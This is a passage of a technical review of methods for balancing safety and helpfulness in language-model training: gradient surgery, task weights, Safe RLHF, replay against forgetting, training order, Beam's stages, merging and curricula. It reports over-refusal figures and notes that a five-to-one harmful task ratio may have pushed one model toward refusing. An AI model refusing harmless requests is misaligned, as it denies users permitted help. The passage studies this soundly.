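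$$g = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\lVert \tilde{G}\rVert}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

A small example in the paper shows why the cap matters. The developer gives the first objective a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95, but the uncapped search gives the first a correction weight of 0.69. These are the losses after 100 steps:

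| Update | First objective | Second objective | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient only | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Uncapped correction | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO protected the less important objective better than the weighted gradient did, but its weighted total was slightly higher. The uncapped correction took this trade-off further and moved away from what the developer had asked for.

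Chen and colleagues tested RACO on BeaverTails with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. They compared it with DPO on a weighted sum of losses and with AMoPO, another multi-objective method. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With lower weights, several win rates fell below 50%, the lowest to 43%. When the two objectives were scored separately, RACO was slightly less harmless than some alternatives but much more helpful at high safety weights, which may explain the lower win rates.

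Any point to which RACO converges is provably a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss also moves toward such points, so the theory does not show that RACO reaches a better one. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while the experiments used estimates from small batches.

### Memory and extra gradients

Unlike ordinary training on a mixture, gradient surgery needs separate gradients or stored directions. Papers report the overhead in different units and for different training setups, so each figure is comparable only with its own baseline.

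| Method | Additional work | Cost with the method | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad, ordinary loss | A safety gradient at every step | 14.4 GB-hours | 7.3 GB-hours |
| SafeGrad, KL loss | A safety gradient and the original model's predictions at every step | 27.7 GB-hours | 7.3 GB-hours |
| OGPSA, fine-tuning | Two general gradients every 30 steps | 2 h 56 min | 1 h 49 min |
| NSPO, Llama 3 8B | A projection matrix for each layer, computed once | 84.8 s per step, 72.1 GB | 81.2 s per step, 68.7 GB |

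SafeGrad measures compute as GPU memory multiplied by training time, and the KL loss nearly doubles this figure because it needs a second copy of the model. OGPSA was slower than safety training alone but faster than adding 10,000 general examples to it, which took 4 hours and 5 minutes. OGPSA also has to store its reference directions, and two of them take about 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number.

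NSPO adds the least overhead because it does not compute general gradients during training and keeps only one layer's projection matrix on the GPU at a time. It was faster than GRPO with a KL penalty, which took 108.5 seconds per step. RACO needs one gradient for each objective at every step, but with two objectives a short formula gives the correction weights.

These safety methods all treat safety as a single objective, although its examples may come from several task types. If a developer has safety and helpfulness data for each of five task types, using PCGrad to resolve every conflict takes ten gradients and up to 90 projections per step. Combining all the safety data into one gradient takes much less computation, but it hides any conflict between, for example, refusing to summarise and refusing to write code.

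## Can task weights do as well as gradient surgery?

Giving safety data more weight is a simpler way to handle a conflict than gradient surgery. The developer chooses a weight $w_i$ for each task and trains on the weighted sum of the losses:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

Sampling has the same effect on average. If each training example comes from task $i$ with probability $w_i$, the expected loss is

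$$\sum_i P(\text{task } i)\; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid \text{task } i] = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

so raising the safety share from 10% to 20% doubles the weight on safety.

A task's share of the examples can differ from its weight in the loss, because many training programs average the loss over tokens. If 10% of the examples are 50-token refusals and the rest are 450-token answers, the refusals get about 1.2% of the weight.

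### Projection as a changing weight

When the helpfulness gradient $g_h$ conflicts with the safety gradient $g_s$, SafeGrad projects $g_h$ and adds $g_s$ with a weight of $\rho$. Writing out the projection gives

$$g_h - \frac{g_h \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s + \rho\, g_s = g_h + (\rho + k)\, g_s$$

$$k = -\frac{g_h \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2} = -\cos(g_h, g_s)\,\frac{\lVert g_h \rVert}{\lVert g_s \rVert}$$

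The projection therefore produces the same update as raising the safety weight from $\rho$ to $\rho + k$. The extra weight $k$ is positive whenever the gradients conflict, and it changes at every step.

With a fixed safety weight $w$, first-order progress on safety is $(w - k)\lVert g_s \rVert^2$, so the safety loss does not rise as long as $w$ is at least $k$. A weight large enough for the steps with the largest $k$ will be larger than necessary on the others. Gradient surgery avoids this by adding weight only when the gradients conflict.

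SafeGrad's projection may add only a little to the safety weight. When a quarter of the customer's data was harmful, the average cosine between the safety and customer gradients was −0.05. At that cosine, and with gradients of equal length, the projection would raise the safety weight only from 1 to 1.05. Most of SafeGrad's advantage over data mixing could come from the larger safety weight it starts with. The projection would matter more if the customer's gradient were much longer or the conflict varied a lot between steps.

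PCGrad projects both gradients, which amounts to raising both task weights. With three or more tasks, the weights are partly random because they depend on the random order of the projections. Some other methods have no equivalent in ordinary weights. OGPSA gives a general loss a negative weight when its gradient agrees with the safety gradient, and NSPO removes directions that need not be the gradient of any task.

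### The case against special methods

Two papers from 2022 argue that ordinary training can match PCGrad and similar methods. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared five such methods with the plain sum of the losses, in which every task has a weight of 1. The experiments covered reading two overlapping digits, labelling 40 attributes of celebrity faces, analysing street scenes, and controlling a simulated robot arm in 10 or 50 tasks.

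They ran all the methods in the same training code and tuned regularisation, which limits overfitting. For the image tasks, they chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results. For the robot tasks, they also normalised the rewards and stored more past experience.

None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad had outperformed it on the robot tasks in earlier work, but most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline was trained better. PCGrad was also about 35 times slower on the face data. With 50 robot tasks, it took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

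Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting. When they removed regularisation from the face experiment, these methods delayed overfitting in much the same way as an ordinary penalty on large parameters. They don't rule out tasks on which the plain sum would do worse.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained small models to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, one for every combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. The best of these models form a Pareto front, the set of results in which neither task can improve without the other getting worse.

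For Chinese and German, a suitable sampling rate could match any result from PCGrad, GradNorm or the other special methods. In most runs, the task weights these methods implied barely changed during training. For Romanian and French, where Romanian had far less data, a split of about 30% to 70% gave the best test results in both languages. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse.

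Xin and colleagues also show how weak tuning can make a new method look better than it is. When they searched only three learning rates at a time, the choice of those three caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed did. On the face data, published error rates for the same plain baseline ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%.

On street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, but most of Xin and colleagues' best models gave less than a fifth of the weight to labelling objects, which has a much larger loss than estimating depth. Neither group tested large language models. Xin and colleagues' main translation model had 120 million parameters, and they left reinforcement learning as an open question.

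### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Minimising a weighted sum of losses with positive weights always gives a point on the Pareto front, but some points on the front may be unreachable this way. Suppose three models have safety and helpfulness losses of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). If the weights add up to 1, the balanced model has a weighted loss of 6, while at least one of the others has a weighted loss of 5 or less. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced model, even though neither of the others is better on both tasks. This cannot happen with convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex.

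Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such gaps occur in small linear networks with too little capacity for all their tasks. They trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict three forces in a robot arm, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered around models that did well on one or two of the forces. MGDA, a method that looks for a step that helps every task, found balanced solutions that none of the task weights had produced.

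This result applies less clearly to safety training. With only two tasks, such as one safety loss and one helpfulness loss, the condition for reaching the whole front always holds in this kind of network. A gap can appear only with three or more tasks, as there could be if a developer treats refusal in chat, translation and code as separate objectives. The theory also shows that a network with enough capacity can reach the best result on every task with any positive weights. Large language models are not linear, so it is unclear which case describes them better.

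*AutoScale* (2025) notes that, despite this theoretical limit, fixed weights have matched or beaten specialized methods in many large experiments. It says the main remaining problem is finding good weights efficiently.

### Tests on language models

The best recent evidence for surgery comes from reinforcement learning. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on equal amounts of mathematics and chat. They tried both ordinary PCGrad and PCGrad applied separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward block in a layer. Applied separately, each module has its own value of $k$, which a single weight on the loss cannot reproduce.

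| Model | Training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama | Surgery on the whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama | Surgery on each module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | Surgery on the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen | Surgery on each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

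Both kinds of surgery beat plain mixing overall, mostly because of better chat scores. Nearly 90% of Qwen's chat improvement with modular surgery came from one test, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. With two tasks, modular surgery had little overall advantage over ordinary surgery, but when the researchers added instruction following as a third task, Llama averaged 32.6 with modular surgery, 30.3 with ordinary surgery and 27.3 with plain mixing.

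These results don't settle whether tuned weights would do as well. For plain mixing, Cai and colleagues tried only three ratios of mathematics to chat on Qwen (1:9, 1:1 and 9:1). They didn't search over weights and learning rates together, as Xin and colleagues did, and they used no safety data.

Surgery should make little difference when gradients are almost perpendicular, because $k$ is then usually close to zero. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) reports this pattern in a video model trained on two tasks. The conflict faded quickly, and surgery brought only marginal gains over plain mixing. Safety and helpfulness gradients are also often nearly perpendicular, so surgery may add little for them too.

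The main comparisons for SafeGrad, OGPSA and NSPO don't test surgery against well-tuned weights, because each used only one ratio of safety data to other data. Chen and colleagues came closer by comparing RACO with a weighted loss at several weights. A convincing test would vary the safety weight and the learning rate together, then check whether surgery gives a lower attack success rate at the same levels of over-refusal and general ability.

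### Raising the weight of lagging tasks

Adaptive methods change the weights during training to try to avoid a compute-intensive search. GradNorm, introduced in 2018, brings the lengths of the weighted gradients closer together and can give more weight to tasks the model is learning slowly. If the helpfulness gradient has length 4 and the safety gradient has length 1, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 make both lengths 1.6. This could be a poor rule for safety, because GradNorm would enlarge the small safety gradient of a model that already refuses reliably.

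AutoMixAlign instead gives more weight to tasks on which the model is furthest from a good result. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, first train a specialist model on each task and record its loss on every example. They then train one general model on all the tasks and measure its excess loss:

$$\max\{L(\theta, z) - L(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

Here $z$ is an example from task $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the specialist for that task. Suppose the general model's safety loss is 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the specialist, and its coding loss is 1.10, compared with 1.05. Coding has the larger loss but safety has the larger excess, so the weight on safety rises. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, the new safety weight is

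$$\frac{e^{0.20}}{e^{0.20} + e^{0.05}} \approx 0.54$$

One version of the method changes the weights in the loss, and another changes how often each task is sampled during training. Corrado and colleagues tested both by training Zephyr-7B with DPO on chat, coding and safety data. The table gives scores in percent. Toxigen measures how often the model's output is free of toxic language, not how often the model refuses harmful requests.

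| Training | AlpacaEval | HumanEval (code) | Toxigen | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 8.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| All data combined | 11.3 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling of tasks | 11.8 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing weights | 17.8 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing sampling | 13.0 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

Changing the weights gave the best average, but the Toxigen score was about 4 points lower than with either fixed mixture. A developer who cared mainly about safety might prefer one of the other models. When the data covered only chat and safety, with a different chat dataset, equal sampling averaged 53.2%, close to the two versions of AutoMixAlign (53.5% and 53.8%). The experiments used only two fixed weightings as baselines, so a tuned one might have closed more of the gap.

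Another of their experiments shows that the way tasks are defined can dilute safety data. They used 10,000 safety examples and ten copies of a set of 250 coding examples, treating each copy as a separate task. Sampling all 11 tasks equally gave safety only 9% of the examples, although it made up 80% of the data. The version that kept equal sampling and changed only the task weights reached at most about 90% on Toxigen in one pass, while the one that changed the sampling reached nearly 100%. A developer who splits helpfulness data into more task types can therefore reduce the safety share without removing any safety examples.

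### A weight set by a safety limit

In all these methods, the weights are a means of balancing tasks. A developer may instead want to set a limit on harm and let training find the weight that meets it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model $R$ to score helpfulness and a cost model $C$ to score harm, with positive costs for harmful responses. The goal is to maximise the average reward $J_R$ while keeping the average cost within a limit:

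$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The average cost must therefore be at most $-d$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this limit into an adjustable weight on cost. Training improves $J_R - \lambda J_C$ and updates the multiplier by

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If the average cost is above the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more weight.

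In the second of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$, and started with $\lambda = 0.5$. If the average cost is −1, then $J_C = 2$, and one update gives

$$\lambda = 0.5 \times e^{0.04 \times 0.5 \times 2} \approx 0.520$$

The algorithm divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, so the share of the weight on cost rises from 33.3% to 34.2%.

Over three rounds, the share of responses that human raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings also improved. New prompts that exposed weaknesses in the model contributed to this result, so it does not isolate the effect of the multiplier. A separate comparison tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the best settings, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.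 This is better evidence for adaptive weighting than a comparison with one arbitrary weight, although values between 1 and 2 might have done better.

The limit applies only to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one response is clearly harmful. Very safe chat responses could likewise offset unsafe translations. Constrained reinforcement learning allows several limits, so a developer could give each task type its own limit and multiplier, but Dai and colleagues used only one.

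Later work enforces the limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the final model meets its limit, and proposes a version with a statistical guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its parameters.

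### Safety penalties in preference data

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from a stricter limit, under which every response must be safe. They avoid separate reward and cost models by using preference pairs with a label for each response, where $s = 1$ means unsafe and $s = 0$ means safe. The reward becomes

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - C\,s(x, y)$$

where $r$ is helpfulness and $C$ is now a fixed penalty instead of a cost model. As $C$ grows without limit, the best model under this reward approaches the best one under the strict limit.

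Suppose an unsafe response earns 2 more points of reward for helpfulness than a safe one but incurs a penalty of 5, and the original model is equally likely to give either. With a standard penalty of 1 for moving away from the original model, the ideal odds of the unsafe response are $e^{2-5} \approx 0.05$, or about 1 to 20.

Very large penalties make training unstable, so BSO also changes the data. It swaps the two responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair when both are unsafe. After this, the penalty changes how strongly each pair affects the update but not the direction it pushes the model. Swapping a pair reverses that direction, which no positive weight could do.

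On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, BSO gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF and several simpler methods, but its penalty still needed tuning. On the smaller model, Nguyen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 and got the best balance at 30. Penalties of 40 or more reduced both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a larger safety weight can worsen the safety measure it is meant to improve.

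### Several rewards at once

In reinforcement learning with several rewards, the scale of each reward acts as a hidden weight. If safety scores for one prompt vary 20 times as much as helpfulness scores, simply adding them makes safety dominate. To prevent this, a developer can divide each score's distance from its mean by its standard deviation:

$$A = w_h\,\frac{h - \bar{h}}{\sigma_h} + w_s\,\frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

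Normalisation lets the weights $w_h$ and $w_s$ have their intended effect, but it can also magnify noise. If every response to a prompt is about equally safe, $\sigma_s$ is tiny, so trivial differences in the safety score count as much as real differences do on other prompts.

Cai and colleagues tested a similar method that normalises the training signal within each task. It raised Qwen's overall average from 40.4 to 41.9, about a third of the gain from modular surgery, so part of surgery's benefit may come from correcting differences in scale. Favouring tasks with large gradients is not a good substitute, because average performance fell as sampling shifted towards those tasks in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025).

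Multiplying two rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, creates weights that change with each response. For small changes in helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$,

$$\Delta(hs) \approx s\,\Delta h + h\,\Delta s$$

For a helpful but unsafe response with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, an improvement in safety counts nine times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness. For a perfectly safe but unhelpful response with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, helpfulness counts ten times as much as safety.

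### What weights cannot fix

Changing the weights cannot supply examples that are missing from the data. Suppose all the safety data consists of chat refusals with gradient $g_s$, and the developer also wants the model to refuse harmful coding requests, whose loss has gradient $g_c$. By the first-order rule, one step on the chat refusals with weight $w$ changes the coding loss by

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, w\; g_s \cdot g_c$$

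If the dot product is zero, even a very large weight has no effect on refusal in coding, and if it is negative, more weight makes refusal worse. This may be why text refusals did not protect translation in Jan and colleagues' translation-tuned Llama3.1-8B. Surgery has the same limitation, because it can only use gradients from the available data.

Task weights also can't resolve contradictions in the data. If the same translation request appears once with a refusal and once with a translation, and the refusal has a weight of 3 and the translation a weight of 1, the model minimizes its loss by refusing 75% of the time. Other weights change that percentage, but the model can become consistent only if the developer decides which response is correct.

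When model capacity is the limit, a larger model can do better on both tasks. Computing a separate gradient for each task slowed the training of Xin and colleagues' translation model from about 12 steps per second to 5. With ordinary weighted training, a model with four times as many layers could train at a similar speed, and it did better on both languages across the whole range of trade-offs.

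## Does the order of training matter?

Task weights and gradient surgery balance safety against helpfulness when a model trains on both together. Most models train in several stages, so developers also have to decide when to include safety data. They can spread it throughout training, give it a separate stage, or put it last. Within a stage, they can order it from easy examples to hard ones.

### Why later training can undo refusal

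A model that trains on one task and then on another often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The first-order rule explains why. Once the mixture no longer includes safety data, every update that conflicts with the safety gradient raises the safety loss, and nothing in the new data lowers it again.

Replay counters forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new stage. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, with these losses for an ordinary task and for safety:

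$$L_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2, \qquad L_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2$$

Safety training has left the model at (0, 0), where the safety loss is zero. Training on the task alone moves it to (1, 0), which solves the task but raises the safety loss to 0.5. If any safety data is replayed, long enough training leads to (1, −1), where both losses are zero. A small share of old data can therefore be enough if some setting of the parameters satisfies both objectives, although training takes longer with a smaller share.

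Ung and colleagues found that safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when it came first, according to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). Putting safety last instead puts the skills the model learned earlier at risk. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a final safety stage restored refusal in reasoning models built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered their reasoning accuracy. Sun and colleagues designed their gradient projection for this situation, treating general ability as the older task to protect.

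*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both kinds of data at once, adding safety reasoning examples to 1,000 science and mathematics examples. A small amount of safety data was enough to restore refusal. The two experiments used different models and data, so comparing them does not show which order is better.

### The same three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six orders. They then repeated the runs with replay, adding the same 500 safety examples to every stage, which made up about 9% of each stage's data.

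The table gives the final attack success rate (ASR) in percent on 240 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Before any of this training, the ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Mistral with replay | Llama | Llama with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 6.2 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 6.7 | 52.1 | 1.2 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 6.2 | 33.8 | 0.8 |
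| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 8.8 | 27.9 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 0.8 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 |

Without replay, every order left both models less safe than they started, and the orders that ended with science questions were the worst. The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's ASR by less than 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points when they came last. Training on code raised the ASR from 5.8% to 30.4% when code was the first task, but lowered it when code was the last.

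Most of these figures come from a single training run. Three runs of the first order that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so the larger gaps between orders are unlikely to be due to chance. With replay, the gap between the best and worst order shrank to less than 3 points, so a developer who replays safety data has much less reason to worry about the order of the other tasks.

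### What should the model replay?

The 500 replayed examples contain 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts that look harmful with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used them in two ways, which correspond to the last two terms of the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logits}}$$

The answers term trains the model on the written responses. The logits term penalises differences between the model's logits and those of the original model, where logits are the raw scores behind next-token probabilities. The replay runs in the table above used both terms. The next table separates them, with percentages averaged over three of the orders. The over-refusal columns use XSTest and the hardest prompts in OR-Bench.

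| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral XSTest | Mistral OR-Bench | Llama ASR | Llama XSTest | Llama OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Replay, answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Replay, logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Replay, both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

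Training on the written answers prevented forgetting, but it also changed how the models behaved. It made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, and it made both models refuse many more harmless prompts. Matching the original logits mostly preserved the starting behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful prompts, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless ones in OR-Bench. Matching logits is therefore a good choice only if the original model already behaves as the developer wants.

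All these methods scored similarly on the three ordinary tasks, despite the large differences in over-refusal. In the two orders tested, raising the share of harmless examples in the replayed data from 30% to 50% reduced Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points but increased its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

A model can also keep refusing after training has changed how it does so internally. After replay with the written answers, removing Llama's refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 71% after replay with the logits.

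Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared replay with other remedies. They trained Llama2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics or Python code. The methods that reuse safety data had 250 stored examples for mathematics and 500 for code.

| Second stage | ASR after maths | Maths accuracy | ASR after code | Code accuracy |
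|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Replay, logits | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Matching the safe model's activations on task data | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

Gradient projection here is the same operation as in SafeGrad, but without SafeGrad's added safety gradient. Projection alone prevented nearly all the damage from harmless data, which is stronger evidence for gradient surgery than the SafeGrad experiments on film reviews. When 10% of the new data was harmful, projection left an ASR of 6.8% to 16.6% across the tasks, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for replay. Removing gradient conflict is apparently not enough when the new data trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

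Replay requires safety data, which developers rarely release with their models. *GR-SAP* (2026) instead collects the model's own responses to a set of safety prompts before fine-tuning, then mixes them with the new task's data. Like matching logits, this can preserve good behaviour but is unlikely to correct bad behaviour.

### Beam's safety training, stage by stage

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) shows how safety behaviour changed from one training stage to the next in a much larger model. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Its developer, Reflection, trained two teacher models from the same earlier model, one specialising in reasoning, coding and tool use and the other in safety, helpfulness and conversation. Reflection then trained a single student model to imitate both.

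The safety teacher started with supervised fine-tuning, in which safety examples made up 1.6% of the data. These examples included direct and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that look harmful. Reflection built this set in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, found prompts that the model wrongly complied with or wrongly refused, and added them to the data for the next round.

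In the reinforcement learning that followed, safety tasks had a fixed share of 5%. Reflection deliberately mixed several kinds of task in this safety environment:

- Single requests, which made up the majority.
- Conversations with at least one harmful turn.
- Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the model's refusals.
- Tool-use tasks, with dangerous actions or harmful instructions planted in what the model reads.

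There was one harmless task for every five harmful ones. A judge model passed responses that refused or safely redirected harmful tasks and responses that answered harmless ones. Its context varied by kind of task. For tool use, for example, the context included the earlier conversation and a description of the unsafe action.

Reflection reports these relative changes on its own conversational safety test:

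| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the safety teacher | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation from both teachers into the student | −4.4% | +9.9% |

The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, these rates were about 86% and 83% after supervised fine-tuning, and about 93% and 74% after reinforcement learning. On that reading, refusal rose by about 3 points and compliance fell by about 1 point between supervised fine-tuning and release.

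The ratio of tasks may explain why reinforcement learning made the teacher more cautious, since a model that refused everything would pass five safety tasks out of six. Reflection saw the same shift toward caution, followed by a partial reversal during distillation, throughout its training iterations. Reflection reports no tests of other ratios, so the cause remains uncertain.

Model size had a larger effect on over-refusal. In early experiments, Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe. Over-refusal fell by a relative 48.7% on a preliminary version of the test, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 3 and suggests that results from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may overstate the over-refusal that the same data would cause in a large model.

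The report does not compare Beam's safety environment with one built from a single kind of task, so it cannot show that mixing tasks caused Beam's results. It does show that a developer can train on a varied set of tasks with a small share of safety data and get a usable balance between refusal and compliance. Beam's balance shifted twice after supervised fine-tuning, so measuring it after only one stage can be misleading.

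### Merging models instead of mixing data

A developer can avoid mixing data by training a separate model for each objective and merging their parameters. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) compared the two approaches for multilingual models and found that merging gave better safety and general performance than training on mixed data.

In its simplest form, merging adds the changes from each training run to the original parameters:

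$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_h + \Delta_s$$

The weakness of this method is that the two training runs are independent of each other. With the two losses from the earlier example, suppose the original model is at (0, 1). Task training changes it by (1, 0), and safety training changes it by (−0.5, −0.5). Adding both changes gives (0.5, 0.5), where the safety loss is 0.5, the same as before any training. Training on a mixture would have reached (1, −1), where both losses are zero. Merging works better when the two changes affect different directions.

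Alssum and colleagues tested a merging method called MagMax, which keeps whichever change is larger for each parameter. It cut the attack success rate after mathematics training from 66.0% to 16.0%. Replay cut it to 0.5% and lost less coding ability, but MagMax, unlike replay, had no access to stored safety examples in the second stage. This is not a direct test of Aakanksha and colleagues' approach, because MagMax merges models from successive stages of one run.

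Reflection merged behaviour instead of parameters. Its student writes its own responses, and at each token a teacher supplies its probabilities for what should come next. Training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's $q$:

$$\sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Because the student learns from its own responses, the teacher can correct mistakes the student actually makes. All safety tasks went to the safety teacher and all coding tasks to the reasoning teacher, while instruction-following tasks went to either teacher with equal probability.

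The student came close to its teachers on most tests. It solved 81.1% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6% for the reasoning teacher. On a mathematics competition, it scored 96.9% and the teacher scored 97.3%. On another coding test, it fell from 43.4% to 40.2%. Without this second step, supervised training on examples from both teachers was not enough to match them.

Separate teachers let a developer tune each objective without affecting the other. The student still has to learn both with one set of parameters, so conflict can return during distillation. The student could also learn to behave like one teacher on some prompts and like the other on others. Reflection tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts, and found no significant loss of reasoning. But the model sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a new output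 format, and needed stronger cues before it behaved like the safety teacher. A test with harmful requests inside long coding tasks would show more directly whether refusal carries over.

### From easy examples to hard ones

Curriculum learning arranges training examples by difficulty. General studies since 2009 have found that starting with easy examples can speed up training and sometimes improve the final model, but few have tested this on safety data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* as the first systematic study of curricula for safety training with DPO.

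They began with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the ability to refuse. For each harmful prompt, they compared the model's own response $\hat{y}$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe one $y^-$ in the training data. With $e$ as a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a response, the score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

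A high score means that the model already responds much like the safe example, so the pair counts as easy. One curriculum simply runs through the pairs from easy to hard. Another samples from a growing pool, which after $t$ of $T$ steps contains the easiest fraction

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

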